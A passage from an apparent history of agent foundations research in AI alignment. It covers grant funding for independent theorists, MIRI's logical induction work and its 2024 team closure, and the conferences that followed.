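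The fund's general rule favoured such bets. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained in their report on May 2023 to March 2024 that managers tended to approve a grant if one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. The managers thought a project with one enthusiastic supporter was more likely to be a great success than one that everyone mildly liked. This helped theorists, whose work often appealed to only a few people. It also gave a lot of influence to a single enthusiastic manager, who might be impressed by an applicant's reputation or writing but have little idea whether the theory was right.

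### Alex Altair's group

Most of the theory grants supported one person each, but in 2024 the LTFF gave Alex Altair $60,000 for a group to work on the agent structure problem. The question is whether a system that reliably behaves like an agent must also contain agent-like parts, such as a model of the world. Altair had received $8,000 the year before to develop a framework for thinking about optimisation.

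Altair used the money to run a small fellowship, and describes its first few months in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. He interviewed four of the fourteen applicants and accepted three, and a member of one of his earlier projects joined as the fourth fellow. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew so much that he couldn't help them.

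By the middle of February 2025 Altair had spent about $24,000 on the fellows, paying them $25 an hour for roughly 1,000 hours of work. This was cheap compared with the $50 that Gleave wrote in 2021 he would be very excited to pay for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time. Altair spent another $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and a series of talks. He also tried to hire someone to write proofs of two theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but it would have cost too much.

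The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two on ideas they had not yet formalized. One fellowship post in *Our Writings* explains the internal model principle. People often state this as the claim that a regulator must contain a model of its environment. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity steady, as cruise control keeps a car at the same speed on a hill. The principle interested the group because it is a way to infer what is inside a system from how well the system performs.

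The fellowship produced no papers in its first three months. Altair thought there were no results worth writing up yet, and that papers written from the existing material would mostly waste readers' time. His fellows had spent most of the three months learning the background, as the members of his previous project had, so he extended the fellowship. He noted that similar programmes did produce papers, but usually by training a small model and running an experiment, or by working under someone who already had a well-developed line of research. He also accepted some of the blame, because each of the four fellows had a different project and he couldn't keep up with all of them.

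Altair was unsure whether he was good enough to lead the group. He had studied graduate mathematics alone and could hold his own in technical conversations, but wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He regarded the grant and the fellows' willingness to work with him as strong evidence in his favour, but added that he had repeatedly seen people win money and followers without deserving them. Readers could send him anonymous comments on his ability. A doctoral student with the same doubts could ask a supervisor and eventually had to satisfy a committee.

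### Living on grants

The LTFF expected grantees to work full time but did not employ them or give them health insurance, an office or administrative help. Its managers usually aimed to pay people without much of a track record about 70 per cent of what they could earn for similar work in industry. They were trying to let people change careers without a huge sacrifice and to discourage applicants who only wanted easy money.

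Suppose a manager thought Ana could earn $100,000 a year in industry. The fund would offer her about $70,000 a year, or $35,000 for six months. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that an employer often handles. By his estimate, Ana would be about as well off as an employee earning $50,000 to $58,000.

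She would also have to apply again after about four months, or risk running out of money, if a decision took the average of 54 days. She might not get another grant even if her work was going well. In 2023 the LTFF put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that had passed its threshold because it didn't know how much donors would give. Established theorists had uncertain funding too. Wentworth received one-year grants in September 2022 and January 2024, so unless the first began late, he would have needed other money for several months. Abram Demski, who wrote "Embedded Agency" with Garrabrant, also had to search for funding.

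In a guide to independent research, Wentworth stressed that he was free to set his own agenda and publish on LessWrong without the usual demands of academic life. The LTFF gave Turner this freedom too, since Habryka supported him without asking him to change direction. But it was more useful to Wentworth and Turner, who could point to years of earlier work, than to a beginner on a six-month stipend. A grantee like Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's postmortem who chose the harder problem, would have only four months of confusion to report when she applied for her next grant.

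LTFF managers recognised that working alone had other drawbacks. Thomas Larsen wrote that people were generally more productive in an organisation, and encouraged one applicant to apply for jobs as well. In another case, the managers thought a master's degree would carry less personal risk than independent research because universities offer more social support and help with mental health.

The fund sometimes paid for theory inside universities. It gave Daniel Herrmann $64,000 so that he could teach less during his doctorate on embedded agency. It gave Cole Wyeth $50,000 for a year of doctoral study at the University of Waterloo, where Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, was to supervise his research on extending AIXI to agents that can reason about themselves. About two thirds of Wyeth's grant went to tuition, which left roughly $17,000 for living expenses. An independent theorist with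 the same grant would have had more to live on, but Wyeth had Hutter's supervision and would get a doctorate if he finished.

### After the LTFF

In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gives several reasons for stopping. When the fund opened, few others made grants in AI safety, but by the time it closed, several funders were handling large numbers of applications. The managers had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh also found that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Grants to individuals, which independent theorists relied on, were among the legally complicated ones.

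Parikh did not want to hand the LTFF's name to new managers, because its reputation rested on the judgement of the previous managers. EA Funds therefore started the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. It mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, and its grants will usually be below $150,000. Individuals can apply at any time.

A theorist with a new project is therefore eligible, but EA Funds does not mention stipends for theory in its announcement. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to train people but too few organisations that can hire them, so it particularly wants to help founders. A request for a third year of funding to think about logical uncertainty would be an odd fit for a fund that specialises in new ventures. The fund also began with only about $1 million, enough for 27 grants of the LTFF's average size, though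 it was trying to raise much more. It warned applicants to expect slow replies at first and planned to publish its first report before the end of the year.

The Risks and Resilience Fund also has to earn donors' trust. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) because the new fund has a different team and scope.

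Other funders are larger but tend to support bigger projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave away about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, an average of nearly $400,000 and more than ten times the LTFF's average. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds alignment research through its Alignment Project, to which OpenAI has contributed $7.5 million.

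Habryka's new fund, Lightcone Commons, is closer to the LTFF. He announced it in 2026, and Parikh planned to send it up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money. Individuals can apply, and Lightcone has already imported almost all the LTFF applications whose applicants gave permission. The first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and others.

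The Commons chooses projects using the S-process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder with $1 million to give and another with $3 million both want to pay a theorist a $40,000 stipend, the first would pay $10,000 and the second $30,000.

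Ana could get funding even if only one evaluator ranked her highly, provided a funder trusted that person's judgement of decision theory. This resembles the LTFF's preference for projects with one enthusiastic supporter, and theorists will again depend on whether any evaluator can follow their work. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due on 23 October.

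## MIRI as an employer of theorists, and the end of its team in 2024

MIRI was the obvious place to apply for theorists who wanted a regular salary instead of a series of grants. By 2017 it had hired many of its workshop guests, and Arbital describes it as the "de facto center" for work on decision theory and Vingean reflection. Its employees could work on one problem for years, show each other unfinished proofs every day, and write long papers together. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, is the clearest example of what this made possible.

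### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be equally certain of both. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit therefore needs different rules for judging how likely it is to be a 7.

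Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5, anyone can buy shares from it or sell shares to it at 50 cents. The definition uses four terms:

- A market is a computable sequence of prices P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and lies between 0 and 1.
- A deductive process supplies theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set of them, Dₙ, which only ever grows. Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
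- A trader is a strategy for each day that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit over time. The possible values on day n come from every way of making sentences true or false that agrees with Dₙ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

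The logical induction criterion is then a single condition:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A reasoner whose prices satisfy this is a logical inductor. The lower limit keeps the definition from counting traders that risk unlimited losses, such as one that keeps buying shares in an undecided sentence and might gain or lose any amount.

The criterion rules out prices that even simple traders could exploit. Suppose a share of φ costs 30 cents and a share of its negation, ¬φ, costs 40 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 70 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. The trader gains 30 cents without knowing what φ means, and could repeat the trade every day while the gap lasted. The two prices in a logical inductor must therefore approach a total of $1.

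Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents as n grows. A trader buys shares in these sentences, limiting its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle the earlier ones before buying many more. About a tenth of the shares pay $1, so 1,000 shares cost $50 and return about $100. The price must rise to about 10 cents, assuming there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

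Prices must also eventually settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, sketches the reason. If the price of φ moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 without end.

The fourth trader exploits a reasoner that becomes too sure. Suppose the price of φ sinks towards zero even though no proof will ever refute φ. The trader buys one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and so does their possible value, since φ might still be true. A logical inductor therefore never lets the price of a sentence fall all the way to zero unless the sentence can be refuted.

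Participants in MIRI's July 2013 workshop had shown that a reasoner with this safeguard cannot also become certain of every true generalisation by checking examples. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the safeguard and gave up that certainty. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof, a logical inductor will never give it a probability of 1, however many even numbers it checks.

#### Finding the prices

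Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that such prices exist. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding more of them each day to one large combined trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader has no reason to buy or sell.

This is difficult because sentences can refer to their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". χ is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously, so that a tiny change in price changes a trader's order only slightly. A trader that moves smoothly from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

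The reflection principle of November 2012 had avoided a similar paradox by letting a reasoner know its own probabilities only approximately. That result gave no way to compute the probabilities, whereas a computer could in principle run a logical inductor. The algorithm is not useful in practice, however. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal", nobody can calculate in advance how long it will take to reach good probabilities, and it has no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

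Logical induction also did not settle the main difficulty in decision theory, which is how to reason about what would follow if something provably false were true. Before 1994, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem has a proof, a logical inductor's probability that it is false goes to zero, and its beliefs about what would follow if it were false are not guaranteed to be reasonable. An agent that can prove it won't take the ten-dollar bill has the same difficulty when it considers what would happen if it did.

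### The work behind the paper

The project began outside MIRI. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls that he and Demski spent part of 2014 on an earlier proposal of his. That April they had started a group in Los Angeles, mainly to study the proposal, and it became the first MIRIx group. They gave up on the proposal because learning that A implies B could make B seem much less likely, which should never happen, since A implies B whenever B is true.

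That August they discussed logical uncertainty at MIRI with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. One topic was how a reasoner could assign a one in ten chance to a distant digit of π being zero. Garrabrant soon proposed a related project, the Benford test, to the Los Angeles group. A method passes the test if it assigns the right probability, within a time limit, to statements whose truth looks random. The group's work led to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in the proceedings of a conference in New York that July. Three of its seven authors listed both MIRI and a university as affiliations, two listed only UCLA, and two listed none.

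MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the logical induction paper in September of that year. All five authors were at the institute by then. The paper is more than 120 pages long, much of it proofs. Its acknowledgements thank 13 people by name, including Demski, Eisenstat and Kosoy, as well as members of the summer fellows programme and three MIRIx groups. A local group was enough to find a good question and a test for answers, but the general theory needed several people who could work on it as their job.

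The work took about two and a half years from the first meetings in Los Angeles. A theorist living on six-month grants would have had to win five in a row and admit in one of the earlier applications that the original idea was wrong. MIRI and a university both supported the project, since Garrabrant was still at UCLA when he attended his first workshop in May 2015.

### Private by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had recently decided to keep most of its new results to itself. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) calls the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected the release to make AI safer in some specific way. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall.

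MIRI had recently begun a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell, and looked for an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. They hoped this would help engineers contribute, since the older agenda had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In both lines, MIRI sought what Soares calls "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His own ideas about infinity at age ten were confused in this way, as were those of the best mathematicians in 1700, before Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts.

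Soares gave several reasons for keeping the work private. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes a long time. He compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, who described his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those discoveries to a few equations. Few people seemed to be waiting for MIRI's ideas anyway. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it did the research.

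He also thought that a better understanding of alignment might help others build more powerful AI. It might be like interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for each calculation. This makes errors easier to control but does not speed up computers, so publishing work like that would be harmless. But it might be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which it would be, and might have to delay publication for years. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had earlier tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

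These fears had begun to affect the research. Soares reported that he and his colleagues sometimes avoided a line of thought because they had not yet worked out whether it would be safe to share. People said they could think more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them pursue an idea before deciding whether to publish it.

Publishing was also awkward because Soares knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report having become slightly less confused about something. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated, and he admitted that his own papers had explained it badly. The lack of a suitable journal is a stronger reason for avoiding journals than for secrecy, since a forum post could have served this purpose, as "Embedded Agency" had shown a few weeks earlier.

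Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, and would receive less criticism from people elsewhere. Donors would have less information for judging its work, and outside researchers would miss out on ideas they could have used. He hoped to make up for some of the difficulty in hiring and wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, but thought MIRI would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. In the same post he said he had solved the original version of one agent foundations problem, on agents that build successors. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he no longer spent much time on writing.

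Demski later gave a less favourable account in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He wrote that secretive research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research receives, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. Secret work had also left him somewhat burned out, because it was hard to see how it could do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that a good enough result would lead to something, but he never knew exactly what. He still thought some research should stay private, roughly the kind that would make AI systems dangerously capable.

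Soares and Demski were both relying on their own impressions, and both could be right. People may talk more freely at a closed retreat and still go wrong over several years if nobody outside checks their work. The MIRI workshops had depended on visitors for such checks, and readers of the Alignment Forum often provided them within days.

### The decision to end the team

By 2024 MIRI's leaders no longer expected research to solve the alignment problem in time. In its April newsletter, the first since July 2022, MIRI (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, though it would continue to support some technical research. It had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), some of its team had found the language models GPT-3.5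 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected and had become more pessimistic as a result.

In a comment on MIRI's strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader welcomed the change but saw a problem for the staff. The reader thought MIRI had probably hired many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that policy work might need very different skills.

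MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had come to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough, and had turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work over the years" and did not criticise its research.

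The institute's senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages money for a group with no legal body of its own. Under that arrangement, donors would have given money specifically for the team, as they did for AI Impacts, which MIRI also sponsored. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but did not explain in the newsletter why they rejected the other options.

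#### Objections and a reply

Several readers wanted to know more, and one asked for a full review of MIRI's agent foundations work. Another understood why the research no longer fitted an organisation that campaigned for a halt, but was surprised that MIRI would not even act as fiscal sponsor. A halt is useful only if people use the extra time, and someone would need to solve these problems before development resumed. The same reader asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat".

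Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it was good that the field existed. MIRI was open to alignment projects that would be valuable with or without a halt, if they were promising and suited the institute. Another reader asked what sort of project he meant and how high MIRI's standards were, but received no answer in the thread.

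Bensinger's reply explains why MIRI stopped paying salaries better than it explains why MIRI declined to be a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor mostly manages other people's money, so it can help a group without expecting much from its research. It also takes on administrative work and some responsibility for what the group does. MIRI may have wanted neither, but Bensinger did not give this as a reason.

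Some people saw advantages in the split. One commenter pointed out that the researchers might find it easier to raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics, and that MIRI could take more controversial positions without affecting the researchers. Another had written an unpublished open letter against the decision, but concluded after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could choose their own agenda and control their own budget.

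### After MIRI

The second commenter had spent several weeks trying to find the team a fiscal sponsor and advising it on how to form an organisation. This looked likely to work for most of its members. But they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the commenter expected the organisation to start as an umbrella for separate researchers. Another reader thought this was the right way to start and warned against forcing people to agree on an agenda.

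Demski wrote in a post of 8 August 2024 that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications had taken up more since. He had decided to stop worrying about money for a while and return to research. Several people, including some who worked at MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly as before.

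Demski planned to keep studying what he calls tiling, which concerns the conditions under which an agent that can change itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. This continues the work on Vingean reflection from MIRI's 2014 agenda. He also wanted to use the results to decide when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He hoped to work more openly than he had at MIRI, with more forum posts, perhaps some academic papers, and research calls that anyone could join.

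Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of many small supporters better than repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. Readers told him that his suggested amounts were far too low. One had chosen $50 a month partly because it was the highest level offered. At that level, he would have needed 167 supporters to earn $100,000 a year before fees. When Demski added a $500 level, someone soon chose it. A reader suggested adding a $10,000 level too, since nobody could choose it unless it was listed.

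AFFINE, a programme created by Mateusz Bagiński, later tried to provide a shared space for slow work on the foundations of alignment. In *AFFINE: a retrospective*, its organisers give a reason much like Wentworth's: funders and training programmes favour quick, recognisable results and so push newcomers towards easier problems. AFFINE began with a seminar. *AFFINE event prep*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, sets out plans for a second seminar, a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub that would support several research organisations. The organisers also intended to study MIRI's old workshops for ideas. AFFINE was still raising money to prepare its next events, and was far from able to pay several theorists a salary for years.

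### One employer

Theorists on MIRI's staff had more security than those on grants, but much of it depended on whether Soares and Yudkowsky still believed in the research. When they lost hope, the whole team lost its jobs at once. A university department can also turn against a subject, but it can't easily dismiss a tenured professor for continuing to work on it, and other universities may still be hiring. After June 2024, someone who wanted a long-term job in agent foundations had few places to apply.

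The 2018 policy may have made the search harder for some of the team. Academic employers and grant managers judge applicants partly by their publications, and researchers could not easily show outsiders their private work. This was less of a problem for Garrabrant and Demski, who both had well-known public work, though even Demski had no funding when he wrote his post in August.

Being based at a university would not by itself have protected the team. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, about ten weeks before MIRI's team ended. The philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. University research centres often depend on outside money and fixed-term contracts, so they can close almost as quickly as a team at a nonprofit. An established subject survives such closures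 because it has permanent posts in many departments, and one faculty's decision removes only a few of them.

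## Theory conferences since 2024

The first ILIAD conference was due to bring more than 100 people to Berkeley in August 2024 to discuss the mathematics of alignment, two months after MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute. Two of its organisers, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had argued in 2023 that the field needed many more scientists from other subjects.

In the discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Matt MacDermott asked whether agent foundations should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. Most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue, and he thought existing mathematical theories of agency did little to explain or prevent this. He thought better theories might be within reach, since few people had spent much time looking for them.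 He hoped that if many people with different expertise tried, a small fraction would discover something fundamental.

Ammann wanted several disciplines to apply their different methods to the same narrow questions and compare their answers, because every theory leaves out some detail and nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to ignore. They could do this only if they had places to meet. She also wanted theorists to work closely with people who study and test real AI systems.

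Gietelink Oldenziel estimated that at least 90 to 95 per cent of academic work in science and technology was predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. But he thought a few small groups develop deep expertise over many years, and that outsiders struggle to tell them from groups that only claim to have it. He therefore wanted alignment funders to behave like venture capitalists and bet on many specialised groups. He also asked whether the name "Agent Foundations" was cursed, and listed alternatives such as "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics".

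### Reverse MATS

The three then discussed what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. MacDermott proposed a programme that would reverse the roles in MATS. A junior person who had read a lot about alignment but had no mentor would become the research assistant of an experienced scientist in a field such as information theory or complexity science. The two would look for a connection between the scientist's expertise and alignment. He first called this "Anti-MATS", but renamed it "Reverse MATS" because people who saw the title thought someone in the dialogue was against MATS.

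The assistant's main job would be to prevent elementary mistakes. Alignment researchers often discuss the possibility that a trained AI system will end up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. A busy professor might not think of this, and could spend a year on a plan that depends on the two goals being the same. Someone with little research experience could point out the problem in the first week.

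Ammann liked the general direction but didn't think junior assistants should be central to it. She asked how senior scholars would find the programme and why they would join. Open applications would not be enough to find them, so the organisers would need workshops, conferences and personal contacts. She had also seen researchers become so interested in the puzzles of agency that they lost any connection with AI risk.

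MacDermott agreed that someone would have to approach the scientists individually. He expected this to be easiest with people who already worked on something related or knew someone in alignment, and gave the mathematician Daniel Murfet as a likely example. He thought strangers would be much harder to persuade. He knew of no good introduction to the case for basic research on agency, especially one respectable enough for an academic to cite when justifying a project.

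Gietelink Oldenziel looked for recruits who cared about alignment itself, believed that it needed new theory, and took large language models seriously. He thought that surprisingly many people in AI and machine learning departments did not take these models seriously. In his view, academics respond to ideas more than to money, so he liked MacDermott's suggestion of a course on agent foundations in the broad sense. He compared the course to Euclid's *Elements*. Hardly anyone has a practical use for Euclid's system of proofs, but it showed Descartes, Newton and Kant what progress by pure reasoning could look like. A course might likewise convince academics that conceptual work on alignment had substance.

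An open call can reach more academics than this discussion might suggest. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited proposals for alignment research, it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The totals do not separate professors from students, or theory from experiments, so Ammann could still be right about senior theorists. Gietelink Oldenziel's view of money looks weaker, since the successful applicants received funding.

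Some people at MIRI, Timaeus, MATS, PIBBSS and elsewhere published a form for anyone working on mathematical alignment, or interested in doing so, from graduate students to professors. These people were scattered, and the group planned to use the resulting private list to invite them to seminars and conferences and tell them about doctoral places and jobs. The group also asked academics who wanted to build links with independent researchers to say so on the form.

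Nobody appears to have set up Reverse MATS. PIBBSS came closest to the proposal's aim of bringing in established scientists. In April 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for PIBBSS's summer fellowship for academics, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. In a later residency run with Iliad, PIBBSS promised to help academics write proposals to large funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. Neither programme depended on a junior assistant to explain alignment to a senior scientist.

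### Three conferences at Lighthaven

The ILIAD conferences provided the meeting place that Ammann had wanted. Iliad, the nonprofit that runs the series, also either started or took over an annual agent foundations meeting at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Conference | Dates | Place | Attendance planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Over 100 |
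| Agent Foundations 2025 | 3 to 7 March 2025 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | 30 to 40 |
| ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD | 25 to 29 August 2025 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Over 100 |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | 2 to 6 March 2026 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | About 35 |
| AENEID, the third ILIAD | 3 to 7 August 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | 150 to 200 |

Each ILIAD was an unconference, in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. Ana could have offered an hour on her new variant of the five-and-ten problem without first sending a paper to a committee. In 2024 the organisers also arranged workshops for people who found so much freedom "scary". Jesse Hoogland led one on singular learning theory, Paul Riechers one on computational mechanics, Tom Everitt one on causal incentives and Daniel Herrmann one on agent foundations. John Wentworth led a fifth, called "How It All Fits Together".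 Participants could attend as many of these as they liked.

Tickets to ILIAD were free, and people who needed help with travel or housing could ask for it. Lighthaven, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, had enough shared rooms for 60 per cent of the participants in 2024. An organiser told one rejected applicant that the conference received many more applications than it had places.

Much of the money for ODYSSEY came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists a $200,000 grant to Epistea, which received the money for the conference. A later version of the entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, lists two grants totalling $326,630. That is about $3,300 for each of 100 participants, and nearly nine times the LTFF's average grant. The conference may have cost more, since other donors could also have contributed.

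The organisers attracted some established academics. They announced James Crutchfield, the physicist who pioneered computational mechanics, and Murfet, of the University of Melbourne, as speakers in 2024. ILIAD (2025) announced both again for ODYSSEY. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* includes a later list of 14 confirmed attendees, copied from the conference's website. Only Murfet and Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, are listed with academic affiliations, but six others have no affiliation listed, so there may have been more academics. Crutchfield is not on the list, but he may still have attended. Most of the listed affiliations are with small research organisations such as Timaeus and Simplex, which did not exist when MIRI held its workshops.

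Iliad planned a larger meeting on the same terms for 2026, followed immediately by one of its Intensives at the same venue. Nobody appears to have published an account of what participants did at AENEID.

### What the other tracks study

ILIAD gave equal billing to three subjects that did not come from MIRI's tradition of decision theory and logic.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses geometry and statistics to study how models such as neural networks learn. It begins with the fact that different settings of a model's parameters can do exactly the same thing. In the tiny model y = a × b × x, setting a to 2 and b to 3 gives the same predictions as setting a to 1 and b to 6. A count of the parameters therefore overstates how complicated the model is. Watanabe's theory replaces the count with a number, λ, that depends on the geometry of the settings that work best.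 For a learner that has seen n examples, each kind of solution has an approximate cost:

nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average error, and the learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.5 and a λ of 5, and a complicated one has an error of 0.4 and a λ of 10. After 100 examples, the simple solution scores about 73 and the complicated one about 86, so the learner favours the simple one. After 1,000 examples, the scores are about 535 and 469, so it favours the complicated one. According to Open Philanthropy, researchers at Timaeus hope to use the theory to explain how a model's training data and design determine what it does in new situations.

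Computational mechanics is the study of how much of the past a system has to remember to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s and never prints two 1s in a row. After a 0 it is equally likely to print either digit, but after a 1 it always prints 0. An ideal predictor has to remember only the last digit, so it needs only two internal states. Researchers at Simplex use this kind of analysis to work out what should be happening inside a neural network that predicts text.

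Researchers who study causal incentives draw diagrams of what affects what, and use them to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Suppose a program earns a reward whenever someone clicks on an article it recommends. Its choice of articles affects the person's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks. The diagram has a path from the recommendations through the opinions to the reward, so the program could gain by changing the person's opinions.

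All three let theorists study existing systems, or simple models of them, which is difficult with the five-and-ten problem. They also had more in common with the rest of AI safety. By 2025 the organisers had added scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check) and debate between AI systems.

### The meetings at Carnegie Mellon, and others

The Carnegie Mellon meetings stayed much closer to the original subject. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited people to "endlessly debate your favored decision theory" and listed updateless decision theory, embedded agency, logical inductors, infra-Bayesianism and reasoning about what would follow from something provably false. Most of the programme would have been familiar to a reader of MIRI's 2014 agenda.

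This meeting was also free, and the organisers provided lunch and dinner, but they could not pay for travel or housing. An independent theorist in Buenos Aires with $1,000 a month from the LTFF would have found it hard to go. The organisers welcomed papers, which authors could still submit elsewhere.

Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes the meeting as the third in the series. The first was probably a 2023 conference, which one person looking forward to the 2025 meeting had enjoyed. When a local student asked whether to apply in 2026 despite having nothing to contribute yet, Iliad encouraged it but warned that space was limited.

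University researchers also held meetings on related subjects, though they did not always mean the same thing by a theory of agents. FAST's *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* advertises a workshop on how the properties of individual AI agents affect the behaviour of a system of them, with the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as a keynote speaker. In January 2026 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held its annual conference, one of the main academic conferences on AI, in Singapore. Alignment had a special track there with its own volume in the proceedings, *40th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)* (2026), although most alignment research is not agent foundations.

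### Rescue or replacement

The new conferences helped agent foundations, which was in a weak position in the summer of 2024. The announced speakers at the first ILIAD included Garrabrant and Kosoy. People who had known each other only through forum posts could spend several days together, along with physicists and mathematicians who might never have read the Alignment Forum. The Carnegie Mellon series gave the older problems their own annual meeting. A new organisation, AIXI Labs, took its name from Hutter's ideal agent. Dellago, who helped announce the 2026 Carnegie Mellon meeting, wrote that AIXI Labs would study AIXI, strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI is dangerous, and develop ways to reduce the danger.

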